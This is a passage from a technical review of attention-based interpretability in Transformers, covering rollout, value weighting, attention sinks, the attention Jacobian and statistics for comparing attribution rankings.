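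Attention flow treats the same weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and finds the largest amount that can flow from a position to an input. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, token 3 gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 from token 1 and 0.4 from token 2. Paths in deeper networks share pipes, so calculating the flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments because computing it was too slow.

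On the verb task, both methods correlated better than the last layer's raw weights with the effects of replacing words (0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, compared with 0.29) and with input gradients (0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow, compared with 0.46). The improvement was much smaller for a pretrained network that classified film reviews, where the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

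Rollout favours the first token in networks that process text from left to right. That token can only have weight on itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Repeating the example's two layers raises the first token's share of token 3's rollout from 0.26 after two layers to 0.53 after four and 0.84 after eight. Abnar and Zuidema tested only networks without this restriction, but they warn that in left-to-right networks both methods will favour early tokens unless one corrects for how many positions each token can receive weight from. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) also expects rollout to work poorly in deep models with long texts, where its scores can become noisy or diffuse.

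### Weighting by value vectors

A position's contribution to a head's output depends on the length of its value vector as well as on its attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore rank positions by the length ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. Suppose a comma has a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.1, and a noun has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2. Their contributions are 0.07 and 0.6, so the comma contributes little despite having most of the weight. It still has an indirect effect, because its weight leaves less for the noun. Derivatives also pass through the value vectors, so this ranking brings attention closer to the Jacobian.

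BERT's inputs contain separator tokens that mark where a passage ends. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens had very large attention weights but generally contributed little. Across heads and sentences, the weight on a separator had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the length of the vector it multiplies. Short vectors mostly offset large weights for special tokens and punctuation, whereas the correlation for ordinary words was only −0.06. More common words also tended to have shorter vectors, but attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency.

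With several heads, one should add the vectors before measuring the length, because contributions from different heads can point in opposite directions and cancel. In the translation experiment, value weighting reduced the best layer's error rate from 47.7% to 41.4% with rows assigned to the next word, and from 29.8% to 25.0% with rows assigned to the word just read. Changing the row assignment reduced the error rate more. Value weighting measures only the contribution to one layer's output, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

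### Choosing heads with labelled examples

The "best layer" in these results is the one that best matched the human alignments, so finding it takes labelled data. Kobayashi and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no labels: use the layer with the largest average contribution. With rows assigned to the word just read, this rule selected the best layer, which had an error rate of 25.0%. With rows assigned to the next word, the rule's error rate was 83.0%, compared with 62.9% for the average layer.

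A few labelled examples can improve the ranking a lot. Zhang and colleagues took 70 questions with known relevant passages and scored each head by how much of its weight went from the question to those passages. They kept the top 16 heads (32 in the largest model), about 1–2% of the total. The table shows the percentage of relevant passages ranked in the top ten on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chats, for this method and an earlier one that uses all heads.

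| Model | All heads | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.2 | 88.3 |

The 70 questions came from LongMemEval too, but the same heads also improved retrieval on CLIPPER, a test of claims about books. But the selection criterion matters. An earlier method looked for heads whose largest weight falls on the word the model is copying. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of that method's top 32 heads were also in Zhang and colleagues' top 32.

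Choosing heads this way makes the method partly supervised, because the ranking now depends on the labels, even though nobody trains the network further. One has to test the ranking on examples that weren't used to choose the heads, because with hundreds of heads some will match a handful of labels by luck. If each of 144 useless heads has a 5% chance of looking good, about seven will. A comparison with gradients is also unfair if only the attention method gets labels, since labels could also help choose the output or the norm for a gradient ranking. In protein models the number of labels can be very small, and Thorstenson selects heads using ten proteins.

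Cohen-Wang and colleagues supervised the weighting of heads without labels for which words are truly related. They removed random sets of words from the input, recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed, and fitted one coefficient per head to predict these changes. This took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model. Because the coefficients are fitted to these changes, they favor heads whose attention reflects which words affect the model's answer, rather than heads that recover the true pairs. They gave good predictions even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average over heads did poorly.

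### Attention sinks and other distortions

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that heads above the bottom two layers of Llama-2-7B put a great deal of weight on the first token, whatever it was. They called such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation is that softmax forces each row to sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and every later position in a left-to-right network can attend to the first token.

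To test whether the content of these tokens mattered, Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-13B predict a book with access to only about 1,000 earlier tokens at a time. They measured perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. It was 5.40 when the model kept the first four tokens along with the most recent ones, and 5,158 when it kept only the most recent. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. The network therefore depends on the sink, so a large weight on it isn't a mistake, but that weight doesn't show which words are related.

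*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token frequently has the largest weight in 98% of heads. Such attention sinks also occur at BERT's separators and at background patches in image models. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found a sink by accident while measuring how average attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight at a distance of exactly 100 tokens was 3.7 times that at a distance of 5, because their sampling had landed on the first token.

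Sinks typically have short value vectors, so value weighting moves them down the ranking. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) added a dedicated sink token to diffusion language models, and in the middle layers its value vector was much shorter than the others. The alternative is to delete the sink's column and rescale the rows, which can change the order of the remaining pairs. Suppose one head has a row with 0.9 on the sink and 0.08 on a word, and another head has a row with 0.2 on the sink and 0.2 on a word. After rescaling, the first word has 0.8 and the second has 0.25, so the first moves ahead even though its head was mostly inactive.

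Not every network has attention sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) trained models that can scale down a head's output directly, and they had no sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found none in models of up to a billion parameters that replaced softmax with an unnormalised sigmoid. Some sinks may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis arguing that the first token carries structured information about the whole input.

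A ranking also means very little when the weights are nearly uniform, as Abnar and Zuidema's raw weights were above the third layer. Suppose 20 positions have weights between 0.0499 and 0.0501. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart, so rounding may erase these differences. One can check for near-uniformity by computing each row's entropy and converting it into the number of equally weighted positions that would give the same entropy. In Dangal and Shakya's measurements for OPT-1.3B, this number falls from about 50 in the first layer to about 2 near the end, the opposite of what Abnar and Zuidema saw. A low number doesn't prove that the ranking is meaningful, though, since a row with all its weight on a sink has the lowest possible entropy.

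Weights can also be almost the same in every example. In the three models for which Dangal and Shakya give figures, attention averaged over many texts was 82–92% lower at a distance of 80 tokens than at a distance of 5. Ranking position pairs by average attention would therefore largely rank them by closeness. Averaging over more examples makes the ranking more stable but no more informative about any single example. To isolate the part of the attention that depends on the question, Zhang and colleagues run the model a second time with "N/A" as the question and subtract the resulting scores.

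### How much the recipe matters

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) compares three of these recipes on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. It takes the weights from the position where the model is about to answer and adds them up for each sentence of the prompt. The three recipes are the mean over all layers and heads, the maximum over them, and rollout. The mean and the maximum were moderately to strongly correlated, with r² (the squared correlation) between about 0.670 and 0.957. Rollout was almost uncorrelated with either, with an r² of at most 0.054. A possible reason is rollout's drift towards early tokens, since these models all read from left to right.

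A network's attention ranking is defined only once one states whether the weights are combined by mean, maximum or rollout. A finding that attention disagrees with gradients, or fails to recover known pairs, applies to the method used and need not hold for the other two.

Each recipe was still very consistent across models. The table gives the median r² over model pairs drawn from five open models. The last column shows how well attention in one model predicted the effect of deleting a sentence in another model.

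| Recipe | Same recipe in two models | Effect of deletion in another model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.904 | 0.005 |
| Maximum | 0.859 | 0.003 |
| Rollout | 0.861 | 0.003 |

The last column has a ceiling well below 1, because the deletion effects had a median r² of only 0.399 between models. Even allowing for that, the attention scores barely predicted the deletion effects. Two models can have nearly the same attention ranking and depend on different sentences, so consistent rankings across models aren't evidence of faithfulness.

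Dangal and Shakya tested average attention by raising the weight on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. Predictions from GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve. However, they had verified the increase only at short distances, and the lack of improvement was at longer ones. Attention weights do contain some information about what the output depends on, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues' fitted coefficients predicted the effects of deletions about as well as methods that run many deletions for every new text.

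## How attention weights enter the gradient

An input affects the output of an attention head through its value vector and through its key, which helps set the attention weights. The derivative of the output with respect to that input is the sum of these two effects, and the input's attention weight is a factor in both. Ranking inputs by attention weight and by gradient in the same network therefore gives related results, but the other factors in the derivative can change the order.

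### The Jacobian of one attention head

Take a head with output cₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼvⱼ at position t, and an input vector xₛ at a different position s. The key is kₛ = W_K xₛ and the value vector is vₛ = W_V xₛ, where W_K and W_V are the head's learned matrices. The query qₜ does not depend on xₛ. One can work out the derivative in three steps:

1. With the weights fixed, a small change in xₛ changes only vₛ, so the derivative of cₜ is αₜₛW_V.
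2. With the value vectors fixed, the change acts through the score zₛ = qₜ·kₛ/√d. Raising zₛ increases αₜₛ and reduces all the other weights, since the weights must sum to 1. The derivative of αₜⱼ with respect to zₛ is αₜₛ(1 − αₜₛ) for j = s and −αₜₛαₜⱼ for every other j. Multiplying each of these by vⱼ and adding them up gives αₜₛ(vₛ − cₜ).
3. The derivative of zₛ with respect to xₛ is (W_Kᵀqₜ)ᵀ/√d.

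Together, these give the Jacobian for the pair:

J = αₜₛ [W_V + (vₛ − cₜ)(W_Kᵀqₜ)ᵀ/√d]

If the weight is zero, the derivative is zero. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but networks that process inputs from left to right set the weights on later positions to exactly zero. A high weight can still give a small derivative, because the two terms in the brackets can cancel, and a low weight can give a fairly large one if the bracket is large.

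The second term contains the difference vₛ − cₜ, where cₜ is the head's average. Since that average includes vₛ itself, vₛ − cₜ equals (1 − αₜₛ) times the difference between vₛ and the average of the other value vectors. The effect through the weights is therefore proportional to αₜₛ(1 − αₜₛ), which is largest at a weight of 0.5 and vanishes as the weight approaches 1. When a head has almost all its weight on one position, small changes in that position's key make almost no difference.

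### An example with three inputs

Suppose every vector is a single number, W_V = W_K = qₜ = d = 1, and the inputs are 2, 0.6 and −1. The values and scores then equal the inputs, and the head's output is 1.62. The table splits each derivative into its two parts (rounded):

| Input | Attention weight | Effect through the value | Effect through the weights | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.294 | 1.066 |
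| 0.6 | 0.190 | 0.190 | −0.194 | −0.004 |
| −1 | 0.038 | 0.038 | −0.101 | −0.062 |

Raising the second input increases the average directly, but it also moves weight onto a value that is well below the average. The two effects almost cancel, so the derivative is larger in magnitude for the third input than for the second, although the third input's attention weight is only a fifth as large.

An input can matter even when its derivative is near zero. If one removes an input and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the output changes by |αₜₛ(vₛ − cₜ)|/(1 − αₜₛ). The changes for the three inputs are 1.29, 0.24 and 0.10, which ranks them in the same order as their attention weights. Attention weights predict the effects of deletion better than the derivatives do in this example, but not always, because deleting an input whose value equals the average cₜ has no effect, however large its weight.

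Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, which removes the second term and makes the derivatives in the example equal to the attention weights. When the inputs are vectors, the Jacobian becomes αₜₛW_V. Since W_V is the same for every position, saliency ranks the inputs of a single head in the same order as attention. Gradient times input gives αₜₛvₛ. After multiplication by the head's output matrix, the length of this vector is the value-weighted score of Kobayashi and colleagues. For one head, value weighting is therefore based on gradient times input with the attention weights held constant.

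The formula needs another term for the querying position, because its vector also determines the query and can change every weight. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives the full expression. When each input is a single number, the extra term is proportional to the variance of the inputs under the attention weights, and *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) uses this term to prove that the derivative has no upper limit. Suppose the querying input is 0, the other two are 10 and −10, and all the matrices are 1. All three scores are 0, so each input has a weight of 1/3. The derivative of the output is 1/3 with respect to each of the other inputs, but 67 with respect to the querying input. Real Transformers normalise their vectors before attention, which limits how large the derivative can get.

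### An exact comparison in a one-layer classifier

Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient for a small but complete classifier. Each head computes a weighted average for one summary position, a final linear layer W_ℓ turns the averages into scores, and the network's output is the mean of these scores over the heads. For K heads, the derivative with respect to token s is

(1/K) Σ αₛ [W_VᵀW_ℓᵀ + W_ℓ(vₛ − c) W_Kᵀq/√d]

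where the sum runs over heads and each head has its own weights and matrices. This is the single-head Jacobian multiplied by the final layer. If a token's value vector is close to the average, only the first term remains, and it can be negative even though αₛ is positive. The final layer can thus turn a high attention weight into evidence against the predicted class.

Lopardo and colleagues point out that, to a first approximation, the gradient is linear in the attention weights, which could explain some of the correlation others have found. They expect average attention to correlate with the mean and the L1 norm of the gradient, but don't expect the same of maximum attention and the L2 norm. It isn't clear why the L1 norm should do better, since neither norm is linear when several heads are added together. They warn that the relationship may not hold in deeper models.

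Lopardo and colleagues made the same comparison for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. For long texts, a word's LIME score is approximately proportional to the average over heads of W_ℓ(αₛvₛ − αₕvₕ), where h is the marker that replaces the word. The leading term, αₛW_ℓvₛ, also appears in gradient times input. If W_ℓvₛ is zero, the final layer discards the token's contribution, and the token's attention weight no longer affects its LIME score. They take this as a reason to prefer gradients and LIME to attention. This is a good reason if the goal is faithfulness, but the mathematics is irrelevant to whether a ranking recovers pairs that are related in the world. The classifier they analyzed also has no skip connections or feed-forward layers.

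### Several heads, skip connections and feed-forward layers

The Jacobians of the heads in a layer add up, so they can cancel or reinforce each other. Suppose two heads each have a weight of 0.9 on word A, but their output matrices map its value vector in opposite directions. With the weights held constant, the derivative for A is zero. If the same heads have weights of 0.3 on word B and map its value vector in the same direction, B has the larger derivative even though its average attention is a third of A's.

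Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much the heads cancel in practice. For the effect through the value vectors, they divided the size of the summed Jacobian by the sum of the sizes of the individual heads' Jacobians. In four trained language models, this ratio was 83–97% of its value for orthogonal heads, which neither cancel nor reinforce each other. There was some cancellation, but it barely affected the order of the tokens, since the rankings with and without it had a rank correlation of at least 0.96.

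A skip connection adds the identity matrix to the Jacobian of a position with respect to itself. This direct dependence does not appear in the attention matrix at all. If Jₗ is what layer l adds, the Jacobian of the whole stack is the product of the factors (I + Jₗ), which one can multiply out:

J = I + Σ Jₗ + Σ JₖJₗ + …

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) writes the Jacobian as a sum over paths from the input position to the output position. Along each path, information either stays at its position through a skip connection or moves to another position through an attention head. A word can therefore have a large derivative, as well as a high rollout score, even if it receives no direct attention weight in the last layer.

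Attention rollout is, up to a constant factor, the Jacobian of a much simpler network. In this network, the attention weights are constants, every head passes on its inputs unchanged, each layer averages its heads, and there is no feed-forward step or normalisation. Its Jacobian is the product of the matrices (A + I), and rollout multiplies the same matrices after halving each one. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) uses similar products to derive an upper bound on the Jacobian of a full Transformer, assuming for simplicity that the attention weights don't depend on the values. Such a bound limits how large a derivative can be, but derivatives with the same bound can be very different.

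The feed-forward step processes each position separately, so it can't connect two positions by itself. It multiplies the Jacobian by another matrix, which differs from position to position and can shrink some directions to zero. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, separated the attention and feed-forward steps in BERT with integrated gradients. They multiplied each token's contribution to each head by that head's contribution to the layer's output, summed the products over heads, and compared the result with integrated gradients for the whole layer at once. The match depended mostly on the baseline for the attention step and very little on the baseline for the feed-forward step. The choice of baseline thus affects pair scores even within a single layer.

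### Depth and mixed positions

In deeper layers, the vector at each position also carries information from other words, so a weight on a position is not simply a weight on the word that started there. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in BERT by differentiating each position's vector at every layer with respect to all the input words. They divided the norm of each derivative by the sum of the norms to get each word's share. The median share of a position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word had the largest share in 30% of cases.

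Brunner and colleagues could still identify 93% of the original words from the vectors in the last layer, using a learned linear map and a search for the closest match in the same text. A vector can thus contain enough information to identify its word while being more sensitive, in total, to the words around it, and this sensitivity matters more for pair scores.

In Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer network for predicting verb forms, the rank correlations between raw attention and input gradients were 0.53, 0.16, −0.06, 0.00, 0.24, and 0.46, from the first layer to the last. Mixing could explain the initial fall, since after the first layer each position also holds information from other words. Mixing can't explain the rise at the end, which may have more to do with the classifier using the last layer's output directly. The correlations varied a lot between sentences, with standard deviations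 between 0.33 and 0.47.

### Attention sinks in the gradient

Attention sinks can rank very differently under saliency and under gradient times input. When the attention weights are held constant, gradient times input for one head is αₜₛvₛ, which is close to zero if the sink's value vector vₛ is close to zero. Saliency depends on αₜₛW_V, so the sink keeps its high rank. These results are compatible because the sink contributes almost nothing now, but a small change to its embedding could enlarge its value vector, which many positions would receive with a high weight.

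*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) found a matching pattern in the gradients of the training loss, which were far larger for the first token's key and value than for those of most other tokens. However, the gradients with respect to the vectors that the skip connections carry changed only mildly in most layers. Normalisation, which lies between the two, divides each vector by its size, so its derivative is small when the vector is very long, as the first token's vector tends to be. Whether the sink ranks first by gradient can therefore depend on whether one differentiates with respect to the vectors before or after normalisation.

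Some sinks do contribute to a head's output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks with near-zero value vectors, which let a head do almost nothing, from sinks that broadcast information to the rest of the sequence. In a two-layer model trained on a broadcasting task, the sink's value vectors were about as large as those of ordinary tokens. Removing every sink before ranking would discard the dependence on sinks that broadcast information.

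A sink's value vector can also point opposite to the value vectors of meaningful words. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports this for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the heads' outputs were smallest at sink weights well below 1. Suppose the sink's value is −0.5 and the other words' average value is 2. The output is zero when the sink has a weight of 0.8, because 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 2 = 0. At a weight of 1, the output is −0.5. In such a head, the sink cancels other words' contributions, which neither its attention weight nor the length of its value vector would show.

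### Different weights with the same output

Another problem with attention weights is that several sets of them can produce the same output. In the example with inputs 2, 0.6 and −1, the weights were 0.771, 0.190 and 0.038. The weights 0.873, 0 and 0.127 also give 1.618, and so do 0.727, 0.273 and 0. The second and third inputs rank in opposite orders in these two alternatives.

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same output when a sequence is long enough. With n positions and value vectors of length d_v, keeping the output the same imposes at most d_v conditions on the weights, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds one more. The weights can therefore change in at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive. BERT's heads have value vectors of length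 64, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 such directions.

Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In the example this gives 0.60, 0.18 and −0.30, so the third input ranks above the second in absolute value, as it does for the derivative. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1. In BERT it was identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and correlated less with it as texts got longer. It also lacked raw attention's peak on separator tokens in the middle layers.

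In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that the proof does not account for how the weights are produced. A head can only use weights that its queries and keys can produce, and the length of the key vectors limits which matrices of scores are possible. In the one-number example, every score is the input times some constant. The output rises steadily with that constant, so only one value gives 1.618, and the head cannot produce the alternative weights above. They conclude that, in general, attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues suggested, but can still be non-unique. They also built variants with longer value vectors or shorter keys, which performed about as well on ten text classification datasets.

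Non-uniqueness may matter less than it seems for comparisons with gradients, because the Jacobian can distinguish sets of weights that give the same output for one text. Two such sets usually give different outputs when the text changes. With the weights held constant, the derivative with respect to the second input is 0.190 under the original weights and 0 under the first alternative.

### More diverse hidden states

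Changing the attention weights also has little effect on the average when the vectors being averaged are similar. If all the vectors were identical, every set of weights would give the same average, and vₛ − cₜ would be zero for every input. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) reports similar vectors in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and updates a hidden state after each word. The average cosine between a hidden state and the mean of all hidden states was between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset. For several datasets, randomly shuffling the attention weights hardly changed the output.

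They then trained the same type of network with a penalty for similar hidden states. On SST, the average cosine fell from 0.68 to 0.20, and accuracy fell slightly, from 81.8% to 80.0%. The table shows the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship, on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary LSTM | Diverse hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
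| SST | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| bAbI 2 | Questions that need two facts | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The correlation rose on all 14 datasets except SNLI. Mohankumar and colleagues report an average relative increase of about 65%, but datasets that started with very low correlations account for much of that. The median increase in their figures is about 31%. Attention also shifted away from punctuation, which received 28.6% of the weight on Yelp reviews before the change and 3.1% after.

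Low agreement can thus result from how a particular network represents its inputs. The experiment shows that training can change agreement a great deal with little loss of accuracy on most of these tasks. It doesn't show that the original networks' gradients were right and their attention wrong, because the penalty changed both.

### Marginal attention and the Jacobian of a language model

In October 2026, Maiorca and colleagues tested how well attention approximates the Jacobian of a complete language model. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector after applying the head's output matrix, averaged the products over every position in the document (counting positions before the token as zero), and summed the averages across heads. They call the resulting total for each token its marginal attention. For the equivalent total from the Jacobian, they took the Frobenius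 norm of the derivatives of each position's output with respect to the token's embedding and summed the norms over positions.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 336 attention heads, on 85 documents. It estimated the norms from random projections at a sample of output positions, because a full Jacobian would have taken too much computation. It also removed the average effect of a token's position in the document, so the two totals couldn't agree just because both were larger for early tokens. It then compared the totals within each document by Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the tokens rank.

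| Comparison | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention weighted by value vectors, same document | 0.635 |
| Unweighted attention, same document | 0.534 |
| Weighted attention and Jacobian from different documents | 0.022 |

Maiorca and colleagues explain the result with what they call a heuristic derivation. For a single layer with constant attention weights, head h contributes αₜₛW_OW_V to the Jacobian, where W_O and W_V are the head's output and value matrices. Multiplying this by the token's own vector xₛ gives a vector of length αₜₛ‖W_Ovₛ‖, which is the weighted attention. Marginal attention sums these lengths over heads, while the Jacobian total uses the norm of the heads' sum, which covers all directions instead of only that of xₛ. The two should rank tokens similarly if the heads don't cancel much and xₛ is a typical direction of roughly constant length. Unweighted attention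 leaves out the length of the value vector, which may be why it agrees less well.

The derivation keeps only the first term of the single-head formula. In the example with three inputs, the second term changed the ranking, so the argument works only if such cases are uncommon or average out over heads and positions. For deeper networks, the argument also requires that paths with several steps either matter little or distribute attention fairly evenly. Maiorca and colleagues estimate that if heads in different layers were randomly oriented relative to each other, a two-step path would be about √(d_head/d_model) times the general upper limit, where d_head and d_model are the dimensions of a head and of the model. For BERT, with dimensions of 64 and 768, this ratio is about 0.29. They note that trained heads that work together are not randomly oriented.

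The correlation may also come partly from the text. Maiorca and colleagues computed the Jacobian totals of four Mamba models, which have no attention, and compared them with the average marginal attention of 67 other models. The correlations were between 0.42 and 0.47, versus 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B's own Jacobian. Some words seem to influence later predictions more than others in almost any good language model. Grammatical role, word frequency and a few other properties of the text predicted the average attention totals with a correlation of 0.52. So a network's attention and gradients could both be high for the same words even if the attention weights were a poor guide to its Jacobian.

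The totals also don't show which inputs are related to which outputs. Suppose word C has all its attention on A and word D has all its attention on B, while C's output depends only on B and D's only on A. A and B then have the same totals under both methods, but the methods disagree about every pair. In their introduction, Maiorca and colleagues describe the approximation as holding between individual input and output positions, but the correlation of 0.635 is only for totals.

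## Measuring agreement between two rankings

One can compare two rankings by their scores, by their order or by their top entries, and the results can point in different directions. Suppose attention and gradients give six pairs, A to F, these made-up scores:

| Pair | Attention score | Gradient score | Attention rank | Gradient rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
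| C | 0.15 | 1.2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.3 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 0.07 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |

### Correlation coefficients

*Pearson correlation* uses the scores themselves. With x̄ and ȳ for the two averages, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation, r, equals 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line. It doesn't depend on units, so it can compare attention weights with derivatives directly. Here r is 0.97, mostly because A has by far the largest score in both columns. Reversing the order of the gradient scores for the other five pairs would still give an r of 0.83. A curved relationship lowers r even when the rankings are identical. For example, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 100 have an r of 0.90.

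*Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, it is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. The squared differences in the example add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. The sizes of the gaps between scores don't affect ρ, so it would be the same if A's attention score were only slightly higher than B's.

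*Kendall's tau* compares the items two at a time. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six items give 15 pairs, and the two rankings differ on three of them (B and C, D and F, E and F), so τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. A τ of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs match. A swap at the bottom lowers τ as much as a swap at the top.

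One should take the absolute values of signed gradients before comparing them with attention weights. Otherwise a pair with a large negative derivative ends up at the bottom of the gradient ranking.

*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) describes two standard versions of Kendall's tau for rankings with tied scores. τₐ is the average over all ways of breaking the ties, and suits comparisons with a reference ranking. τ_b corrects for the information lost through ties, and suits comparisons where neither ranking is the reference, as with attention and gradients. Breaking ties by item number inflates agreement, because tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. If two methods give the same 50 of 100 pairs a score of zero, this adds 1,225 false matches, about a quarter of all comparisons. In a network that reads from left to right, half of all ordered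 position pairs are zero under both methods, so the comparison should leave them out.

### Overlap at the top of the lists

Researchers usually follow up only the highest-ranked pairs, so they often compare just those. *Top-N overlap* is the number of pairs that both methods rank in their top N, often given as a share of N. The *Jaccard index* is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs across the two lists. Neither measure depends on the order within the top N or on the ranking below it. For lists of equal length, an overlap share of o gives a Jaccard index of o/(2 − o), so an overlap of 50% is the same result as a Jaccard index of 0.33.

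| N | Shared pairs | Overlap | Jaccard index | Shared pairs expected by chance | Probability of sharing at least as many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.60 | 2.67 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.67 | 4.17 | 1.00 |

The methods agree completely at N = 3 but on only half the list at N = 2. Agreement is lower at N = 2 only because the cutoff falls between B and C, whose gradient scores are close (1.1 and 1.2).

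*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) avoids a single cutoff by averaging the overlap at every depth. If A_d is the overlap share for the top d items,

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d

where p is a number between 0 and 1. A small p puts almost all the weight on the top of the list. RBO also works when the two lists contain different items. In the example, if one treats the overlap as complete beyond the sixth place, RBO is 0.92 for p = 0.9 and 0.85 for p = 0.5. The value of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks. Two lists of the same six items always overlap fully at depth six, so even a completely reversed ranking gets 0.68 for p = 0.9 (but only 0.09 for p = 0.5).

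### Chance levels

If one draws two lists of N items at random from M items, they share N²/M on average. This is because each of the N items in one list has a probability of N/M of being in the other. The probability of exactly k shared items follows the hypergeometric distribution,

P(k) = C(N, k) · C(M − N, N − k) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. To test whether an overlap exceeds chance, one adds up these probabilities from the observed k to N. The last column of the table shows the results. At N = 5, four shared pairs is slightly below the chance level, and it is also the lowest overlap possible, since only one of the six pairs can be missing from each list.

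A raw percentage therefore means little without N and M. For the top 50 of 100 pairs, the overlap expected by chance is 50%. For the top 10 of 1,000, chance gives an average of 0.1 shared pairs, and five or more, also a 50% overlap, would occur less than once in 100 million random draws. One DNA model averaged 2.2 shared items in the top 20, which would be near the chance level of 2 with 200 candidates but 22 times the chance level with 4,000.

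The overlap between two rankings can be well above chance and still be small. With 10,000 pairs and N = 1,000, two random lists would share 100 pairs on average. An overlap of 130 would be highly statistically significant, but 87% of each list would be missing from the other.

The hypergeometric test also assumes that every set of N pairs is equally likely. Pair scores usually have structure that makes this false, and that structure alone can make two methods share far more than N²/M pairs.

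### A long tail of near-zero scores

Suppose two methods rank 1,000 pairs of inputs and have the same top ten in the same order, while the other 990 scores are noise close to zero. The top-10 overlap is then 100%, but Kendall's tau is only about 0.02 and Spearman's ρ about 0.03, because 98% of all comparisons are between two of the 990 noisy pairs.

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives an example in which two methods score the words in "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other gives it 0.80. Both score the remaining six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but rank them in opposite orders. Kendall's tau is −0.43, while Pearson's r is 0.99. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar case in a trained Transformer. For one sentence from a film review, the methods highlighted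 roughly the same words, but their average Kendall's tau was 0.01.

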